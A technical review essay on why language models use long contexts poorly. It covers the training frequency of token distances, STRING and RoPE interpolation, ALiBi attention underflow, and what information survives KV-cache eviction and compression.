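Information from the start of the input likely fades because models are trained on few long distances between tokens. An, Zhang and colleagues proposed this in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) to explain why most open models of the time had an effective context length of less than half their training length.

A sequence of $L$ tokens contains $L-1$ pairs of tokens that are one place apart but only one pair that is $L-1$ places apart. In general, distance $i$ occurs $L-i$ times. For a collection of training sequences $s$ with lengths $|s|$, the number of times the model sees distance $i$ is

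$$f(i) = \sum_s \max(|s| - i,\ 0)$$

If every training sequence has the full length $L$, the share of token pairs more than $tL$ apart is about $(1-t)^2$. That is 25% for distances beyond half the training length, 6% beyond three quarters and 1% beyond nine tenths. Real documents are often shorter, which makes long distances even rarer. When SlimPajama, a public training corpus, was cut into sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, less than 20% of pairs were more than half that length apart, and less than 5% were more than three quarters of it apart.

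The rarity of long distances in training fits the shift in position bias well. Suppose the question comes at the end of an input that fills the window. Text at the start is nearly a full window away from the question, a distance the model rarely saw in training, while text in the middle is only half a window away. Rare distances should therefore hurt the model's use of the start first, and only once the input is longer than about half the window. Veseli and colleagues similarly guess that models were trained more heavily on short sequences.

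An and colleagues tested the idea by training two models with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a trillion tokens of SlimPajama. One was trained on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens and the other on sequences of up to 4,096. After every 10 billion tokens of training, they hid four six-digit numbers in a text and lengthened it in steps of 128 tokens until the model could no longer find at least two of them. They defined the model's effective length as the longest text in which it still found two.

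The model trained on 4,096-token sequences reached an effective length of 1,400 tokens after 400 billion training tokens, while the one trained on 2,048-token sequences needed about a trillion. The formula predicts most of this difference, because pairs of tokens 1,400 apart occur about 2.1 times as often per training token in full sequences of 4,096 tokens as in full sequences of 2,048. Each model's training data had included about 100 billion pairs of tokens 1,280 apart by the time the model reached an effective length of 1,280.

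Two small models can't establish a general law, and their results have another possible explanation. Longer training sequences also contain more cases in which distant text helps predict the next word. The models may have needed those examples to learn to search far back, rather than more training on the distances themselves. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list rarely trained positions as one of several limits on context use, along with weakening position signals and attention dilution.

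### Replacing rare distances with common ones

An and colleagues also found a way to change the distances without retraining the model. Their method, STRING, leaves short distances alone and makes long ones look shorter. If two tokens are $d$ places apart, RoPE rotates the query as if the distance were

$$d' = \begin{cases} d & \text{if } d < S \\ d - S + W & \text{if } d \ge S \end{cases}$$

$S$ is a third of the training length, and $W$ is 128. With a training length of 120,000, $S$ is 40,000, so the model treats a token 100,000 places back as if it were 100,000 − 40,000 + 128 = 60,128 places back. The rarest third of distances no longer occurs, except for the first 128 of them.

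The drawback is that some tokens now appear to be the same distance away. A token 40,500 places back and a token 628 places back both appear to be 628 places back. Adding $W$ prevents this for the nearest 128 tokens, whose exact order matters most for fluent text.

The table compares scores with and without STRING. An and colleagues ran the needle tests at each model's full training length and RULER at 128,000 tokens.

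| Model | Test | Ordinary RoPE | STRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Four needles | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Four needles | 52.8 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Four needles | 66.0 | 95.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RULER | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | RULER | 66.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2 72B | RULER | 53.7 | 84.6 |

This intervention is stronger evidence than the training curves because it left the weights unchanged. The models therefore already had much of the ability to find distant text, and could use it once the rotations resembled those seen in training. This counts against the rival explanation, at least for large models.

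Shorter distances might help for reasons other than the model having trained on them more, for instance if attention heads give more weight to nearby text. Three older methods, ReRoPE, Self-Extend and DCA, also replace unfamiliar distances with familiar ones, but they slightly lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on RULER, to between 74.4 and 76.8. Changing the distances is therefore not enough by itself, although these methods were designed to extend a model beyond its training length and may preserve distances less precisely than STRING does. A better control would shift distances that were common in training, which shouldn't help if rarity is the problem.

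STRING's benefit is also uneven. On InfiniteBench, a set of nine long-text tasks, it raised Llama 3.1 70B's average score from 45.3 to 56.9. About 70% of that gain came from one task, looking up a value by its key, where the score rose from 2.2 to 76.1. On questions about English novels, the score rose only from 13.7 to 16.7.

Llama 3 8B had almost no room to improve. Long distances make up a small share of its training pairs too, so a small share alone doesn't cause failure. In An and colleagues' account, performance depends on how many examples the model has seen in total. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which improved a lot, had first trained on shorter texts and then continued on longer ones. Running STRING on Veseli and colleagues' passages would connect the two lines of work by testing whether accuracy at the start recovers in a full window.

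### Past the training length

Distances beyond the training length are a harder problem because they never occur in training. In a head with 128 numbers per key and a RoPE base of 10,000, the slowest-turning pair of numbers rotates by at most 14 degrees over a training length of 2,048 tokens.

Suppose a query and a key match perfectly in that slowest pair before rotation. Within the training length, the pair still adds at least 97% of its full amount to the attention score. At a distance of 16,384 tokens, the pair has turned by 108 degrees. The cosine of that angle is −0.32, so the same match now lowers the score. A head that relies on slow pairs to recognise content can therefore fail to attend to a matching token. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp et al., 2026) cites work on Google's Gemma suggesting that heads do use slow pairs in this way.

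Schröder and colleagues trained models with 148 million parameters on sequences of 2,048 tokens and tested them on retrieving a password from up to 4,096 tokens back. The models with RoPE scored zero beyond the training length. Position bias may also change beyond the training length. Rizwan and colleagues trained a small standard model that favoured the start of the text by 10.9 percentage points at its training length of 96 tokens, but favoured the end at 768 tokens. However, the size of the start bias varied by 16.5 points between training runs.

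Interpolation methods shrink the rotations so that a longer text stays within the range the model saw in training. The simplest, linear interpolation, divides every position by a factor $s$. Extending a model from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens requires an $s$ of 4, so a token 16,000 places back gets the rotation originally used for one 4,000 places back. Neighbouring tokens then differ by only a quarter of the usual rotation, which makes word order harder for the model to read.

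NTK-aware interpolation avoids most of this by slowing only the slow pairs. It raises the RoPE base from $b$ to

$$b' = b\, s^{d/(d-2)}$$

where $d$ is the width of the key. With a base of 10,000, a width of 128 and $s = 4$, the new base is about 40,900. The fastest pair then rotates as before, the slowest rotates at exactly a quarter of its old speed, and the others fall in between. YaRN, another widely used method, also slows the pairs by different amounts.

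These methods remove rotations that the model never saw in training, but not those it rarely saw. In the linear example, the most distant text still gets the rarest rotations. Developers can train further on long texts, but long distances are rare in those too. Llama 3.1 70B had both a rescaled base and long-text training, yet its effective length on RULER was 64,000 tokens, half its training length.

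Familiar rotations don't guarantee retrieval either, since BlockSearch failed on large document sets even though none of the distances were new. Any test of a longer context has to separate the effect of unfamiliar distances from the effect of more competing tokens.

### When ALiBi's weights round to zero

ALiBi was meant to avoid the problem of unfamiliar rotations. It doesn't rotate anything, but subtracts a penalty from each attention score:

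$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} - m\,(i-j)$$

Each head has a fixed slope $m$. In a layer with 16 heads, the slopes usually run from 0.71 down to 1/256, so some heads attend mostly to nearby text and others can attend further back.

Schröder and colleagues point out that the penalty eventually makes attention weights too small for a computer to represent. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, and $e^{-87.3}$ is about the smallest number that common 16-bit and 32-bit formats store at full precision. If we ignore the tokens' content, the steepest head reaches that limit at a distance of 124 tokens and the flattest at 22,358. Beyond that distance, the weight can become exactly zero, and the head then gets no information from the token. (The paper gives a limit of −92.18 for the 16-bit format, but its distances match −87.3.) By 2,048 tokens, more than a third of the attention weights in such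 a layer are zero.

They measured similar shares in three trained models, BLOOM, Falcon-RW and MPT. Schallon (2026) had already reported in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* that 31–44% of the attention heads in BLOOM models collapse, and attributed the collapse to ALiBi.

Schröder and colleagues trained small models with different versions of the penalty to see whether the zeros matter. The table shows average accuracy over a range of distances, where 1 is perfect. In the password test, filler text follows the password. In the needle test, the password is inside a real document.

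| Position encoding | Password, up to 2,048 tokens | Password, beyond | Needle, up to 2,048 tokens | Needle, beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| ALiBi | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| ALiBi, penalty limited to 87 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| ALiBi, logarithm of distance | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

Some weights do round to zero, but the steep penalty is the more likely cause of the poor retrieval. Limiting the penalty to 87 prevents the rounding but didn't improve retrieval, probably because a weight of $e^{-87}$ is also too small to be useful. The steepest head's weights are already negligible at a distance of 50 tokens, long before any of them round to zero. Schröder and colleagues suggest that the zeros may do more harm in training, where they block the learning signal from distant tokens. But a weight of $e^{-87}$ would pass on almost no signal either,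 and their version trained with the limited penalty did no better.

Replacing the distance with its logarithm makes the penalty much smaller. At 2,048 tokens, the steepest head's penalty falls from about 1,450 to 5.4. Passwords beyond the training length became much easier to find, but needles in real documents became harder to find at every range. This may be because a weaker penalty lets more of the surrounding text compete for attention, which does less harm when that text is repetitive filler.

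## What survives after a token leaves the window?

When a text outgrows the available memory, a system can drop the oldest tokens in two ways. It can cut them from the text and rerun the model on the rest, in which case the model recomputes every vector without them and no information from them remains. Or it can evict their keys and values from the KV cache and keep the other entries. The model computed those entries when it could still attend to the evicted tokens, so they may contain some information from them.

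### How far information can travel

With an attention window of $W$ tokens, a position can attend to itself and to the $W-1$ positions before it, so one layer moves information at most $W-1$ places. The next layer reads vectors that already contain what the first layer moved, and can move it another $W-1$ places. DeLise and Cromelin write $R_\ell$ for the greatest distance after $\ell$ layers:

$$R_0 = 0, \qquad R_{\ell+1} = R_\ell + (W-1), \qquad \text{so} \quad R_L = L(W-1)$$

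Text up to 16,352 tokens back, but no further, can therefore influence a model with 32 layers and a window of 512 tokens. Each jump takes information up one layer, and nothing takes it from the top layer back to the bottom, so a rolling cache can't preserve information forever as a recurrent network could in principle. The model can get past this limit only by writing the information out, because a written token starts again at the bottom layer.

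A model may not use every path that information could take. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the effective reach is proportional to the window size $W$, regardless of the number of layers. A blog post, *what i've been reading* (2025), gives the derivation. If attention supplies a share $\alpha$ of each layer's output and the residual path supplies the rest, each jump multiplies a token's influence by $\alpha$. A token $d$ places back needs at least $d/W$ jumps, so its influence is at most about $\alpha^{d/W}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that is 1% at a distance of two windows.

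This argument accounts for how much each jump reduces a token's influence, but not for the many ways to choose the layers in which the jumps happen. If attention is spread evenly over the window, information makes $\alpha L$ jumps on average, and each covers about half a window. With 32 layers and $\alpha = 0.1$, the average distance is 1.6 windows, and nearly a third of the influence comes from more than two windows back. So depth extends the reach, but much more slowly than the formula for the maximum suggests. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) likewise reports that the measured reach grows slowly and is weighted towards recent tokens. None of this covers a head that gives most of its weight to one important token.

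### Five models with a rolling cache

DeLise and Cromelin tested whether trained models use these paths. The models read each prompt with a cache that kept only the newest 512 positions, then chose among four candidate codes, so chance accuracy was 25%. For comparison, the same models recomputed everything from the last 512 tokens of text.

The final token attends to itself and 512 cached positions, so it can still attend to a code one position outside the last 512 tokens. At that distance, all five models were right every time when the prompt introduced the code with "The secret code is:". They averaged 92% with the long version, "The secret code is defined by the following identifier:". The table shows the results when the code was further back and the final token could no longer attend to the code's own cached entry.

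| Model | Short version, 1 place out of reach | Long version, 1 place out of reach | Long version, 9 places out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | 30% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | 35% | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 98% | 96% |

Recomputing from the last 512 tokens gave results at chance level.

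These distances are a weak test of storage, because the question takes up roughly the last ten tokens of the prompt. When the code is one place out of reach, only the last token can't attend to it. The words "secret code" in the question could still attend to the code, and the last token could then get it from them. Llama's drop from 79% to 56% fits this explanation, since fewer of the question's tokens can attend to the code at the greater distance.

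A third experiment removes the problem. The prompt first states that the secret code is whatever follows a certain marker. The marker and the code appear after 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler, followed by more filler and then the question. In the harder versions, the code is 32 to 256 tokens before the start of the last 512, so it has left the cache before the question begins. Any surviving information about the code must be in the cache entries of filler tokens.

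| Model | Gap between definition and code under 512 tokens | Gap of 512 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 95.4% | 62.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.2% | 39.9% |

With the wide gap, the other three models stayed close to chance. Each figure in the right-hand column is an average over 1,200 trials, so even Mistral's 39.9% is clearly better than guessing, though it would be useless in practice.

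### Two routes

DeLise and Cromelin propose two explanations. In the first, the code is still in the cache but the words that define it are gone. The model computed the code's cache entry when it could still attend to "The secret code is", so the entry may mark the code as the secret. When the code came after the long introduction and was the first of the last 512 tokens, the rolling cache averaged 95.8% and recomputation averaged 40.2%. All five models benefited in this way.

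The second route, latent information relay, must explain the cases where the code's entry is gone too. While the code's entry was still in the cache, a later token attended to it, so that token's own entry contains information about the code. The final token attends to this entry, or to the entry of another token that attended to it.

The hardest setting may be easier than it looks because the prompt, as described, contains only one code, surrounded by filler. A model could carry the code forward because it stands out, even if the definition is lost. However, Glimmer's fall from 95.4% to 62.9% suggests that the definition does help. Adding a second marker with a different code would show whether the model can still select the right one.

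DeLise and Cromelin stress that their evidence is behavioural and doesn't identify which entries carry the information. The two models that did best were designed with sliding-window attention, but the five models also differ in size, training data and numerical precision, so the comparison can't show that sliding-window attention is the reason. To test this, they suggest training matched models with and without a rolling cache. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) offers some indirect support for the idea. It studies a model that combines sliding-window layers with a recurrent memory, and shorter windows made that memory work better because the model couldn't rely on attention for distant text.

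The rolling cache also evicts the attention sink at the start of the text, which could explain some of the failures but not all of them. In the third experiment, four of the five models did well when the code was still cached and the gap was short, even though they had already processed more than a hundred tokens since losing the first token. Keeping the first few tokens in the cache would be an easy way to control for this.

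### Hiding a record after the model has read it

*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) provides causal evidence that later entries preserve information from earlier text. The researchers gave models 600 short histories of facts that change. In one history, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and a later update names a different creator. For a question about the past, the researchers asked who employed the original creator.

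The model read the whole history, after which it could no longer attend to the old record about the creator. In the first version of the test, the later entries stayed as they were. In the second, they moved up to close the gap, which changed their positions but not their content. In the third, they were recomputed with the record hidden and all positions unchanged. The table shows accuracy on questions about the past.

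| Model | Nothing hidden | Later entries kept | Later entries moved | Later entries recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.8% | 80.2% | 81.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 82.3% | 82.2% | 44.8% |

The models could attend to the same tokens in each of the last three columns, so the large drop must come from what the later entries contained. That information also made the models worse at answering questions about the present, where recomputing the entries raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.7%.

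In 520 of the 600 cases, the answer was still in the visible text, so the later entries mostly had to preserve a link between facts, which corresponds to DeLise and Cromelin's first route. Another of Zhou and colleagues' tests comes closer to relay. An old record gives a duration as 12 hours, and a new one changes it to 18, referring to the earlier unit without naming it. With the old record hidden, Qwen3-32B still gave the full answer, "18 hours", in 36 of 60 such cases. It did so in 3 when the old record was deleted and the rest recomputed. Some of the 36 may be guesses, but the model can guess equally well after recomputation.

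### Whether the cache is redundant

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, argue that the KV cache is entirely redundant, which seems to leave no room for anything to survive in it. Their argument starts from how a layer computes keys and values. If $x_j$ is the residual vector that enters the layer at position $j$, then

$$k_j = R_j\big(\text{norm}(x_j)\,W_K\big), \qquad v_j = \text{norm}(x_j)\,W_V$$

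where norm rescales the vector, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are fixed matrices, and $R_j$ is the RoPE rotation for position $j$. Anyone who has $x_j$ can recompute the cached entry. In six models with up to 4 billion parameters, the recomputed entries matched the cached ones exactly in every layer with full attention. In sliding-window layers the values matched but the keys didn't, which the researchers attribute to positions counted from the start of the window.

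The two papers agree because a surviving entry contains nothing beyond its own residual vector $x_j$, but that vector can contain traces of evicted text. Above the first layer, $x_j$ depends on the tokens that position $j$ attended to. To get the same vector again, a system must have stored it or must rerun the model on the whole history. Rerunning the model on only the last 512 tokens gives a different $x_j$ and therefore different keys and values.

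Qasim and colleagues' method, KV-Direct, doesn't discard any past tokens either. It stores one residual vector for each, which takes 5 kilobytes per token in Gemma 3 4B, compared with 136 for the cache. But the equations above need a separate vector for each layer, and storing all 34 would take 170 kilobytes per token, more than the cache. With only one vector per token, the model has to rerun every layer above the one the vector came from, including attention to earlier tokens. If the vector comes from the bottom of the network, it identifies only the token, so storing it is equivalent to storing the text.

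### Which entries a model can do without

Eviction methods test how much of the cache a model needs in practice. H2O (2023) keeps the tokens with the highest cumulative attention, based on the observation that a small set of tokens, the heavy hitters, gets most of the attention over a long text. According to *vToken* (2026), H2O's developers reported that it could halve the cache with only a limited rise in perplexity. SnapKV (2024) scores tokens using only the attention from the most recent queries. *BellowsKV* (2026) explains that SnapKV smooths these scores so that a chosen token's neighbours are kept too.

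Mai and Kim multiply a token's attention weights by the length of its value vector after the output matrix is applied. They tested their method on Llama 3.1 8B with an average of 128 cache entries per head, on 16 datasets from LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks. It scored 45.2 on average, compared with 49.5 for the full cache, 42.3 for SnapKV and 38.9 for StreamingLLM, which keeps only the first and the most recent tokens.

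On one of these datasets, which tests passage retrieval, StreamingLLM scored 99.5, the same as the full cache. This is probably because these methods evict entries only after the model has read the whole prompt, including the question. The last tokens, which stay in the cache, could attend to the right passage before it was evicted. High scores after eviction can therefore occur because information has already moved into the remaining entries, or because the evicted entries were never needed.

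The exact effect of removing one entry is easy to calculate. When a head with output $o$ loses a token with weight $a_j$, the other weights grow to fill the gap, and Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, give the change in the output as

$$\Delta o_j = \frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(o - v_j)$$

A token whose value equals the head's output can be removed without changing that output. In the four-token example from the beginning, Mai and Kim's score ranks ";" above the first "code", as does norm-based weighting (again leaving out the output matrix). But removing ";" changes the output by only 0.14, compared with 0.63 for the first "code", because the value of "code" is further from the output. The formula covers one head at one step, so it doesn't show which entries later queries will need.

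Go and Park found that heads attend to the prompt differently once the model starts to write. They ranked heads by how strongly each attended to a single position in the prompt. The ranking at the last prompt token correlated at 0.58 with the ranking over the whole answer, compared with 0.77 for the ranking at the first written token. When they waited until the first written token with real content to choose which cache entries to keep, Llama 3.1 8B retained 95.7% of its full-cache accuracy on RULER with a tenth of the cache.

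*Make Each Token Count* (2026) adds that many entries are useful only for part of an answer, though sinks and delimiters stay useful longer. *KVpop* (2026) trains a model to choose which entries to keep. In the one sequence the paper shows, a sample of mathematical reasoning, KVpop dropped plain numbers more often than "=", "Thus" or "multiplies". Perhaps these other tokens already held the information the model needed from the numbers, but the paper doesn't test this.

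Eviction does more harm when it happens before the model receives the question. In *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026) tested five models on passages of up to about 1,300 words. In their main setting, they removed cache entries before asking anything. Moderate eviction left accuracy largely intact. When around 90% of entries were removed, false answers rose sharply, as did the share of answer tokens evicted from every head.

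They conclude that the model then can't retrieve the answer. The relay experiments show that this isn't strictly true, since other tokens may still carry the answer. But losing the answer's own entries should matter less if relay were reliable in these models. The link between losing those entries and failing to answer is a correlation, because the same amount of eviction also removes most of the surrounding text. Evicting only the answer tokens, from every head, would be a cleaner test.

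### Interventions that would locate the relay

DeLise and Cromelin propose intervening on the retained entries and tracing the path with attribution graphs. Their prompts are well suited to activation patching. As before, an experimenter would take an "ER" prompt and a matching "NG" prompt, but process both until the code has left the cache. The remaining tokens are identical, so any difference between the two caches must come from the code. The experimenter could then copy entries from one run into the other, a few positions and layers at a time, and see which ones switch the answer.

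*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used this kind of transplant on models that process a row of meaningless dots before giving a sum. Replacing the entries at the dots with those from a run with a different first number moved that run's answer from 88th to 18th place among the model's predictions. Replacing only the entries at the 12 positions where the researchers could most often read out the number produced 93% of this shift.

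In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) took two models, one fine-tuned and one not, and copied one model's cache into the other, extending the copied part token by token. For habits such as always answering in German, most of the effect came from a few positions, including parts of the system prompt and the last token before the answer. Those positions were the same in every training example. Filler in a rolling cache has no such fixed positions, so a relay there may be spread over more positions.

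Patching would show where the information is after the code has left the cache. To find out when the model stored it, one could block chosen filler tokens from attending to the code while it is still in the cache. If blocking has an effect only for the tokens right after the code, the model copies the information at once, and later tokens must pass it on. If several tokens carry it in parallel, blocking them one at a time would have little effect, because the others would still carry it.
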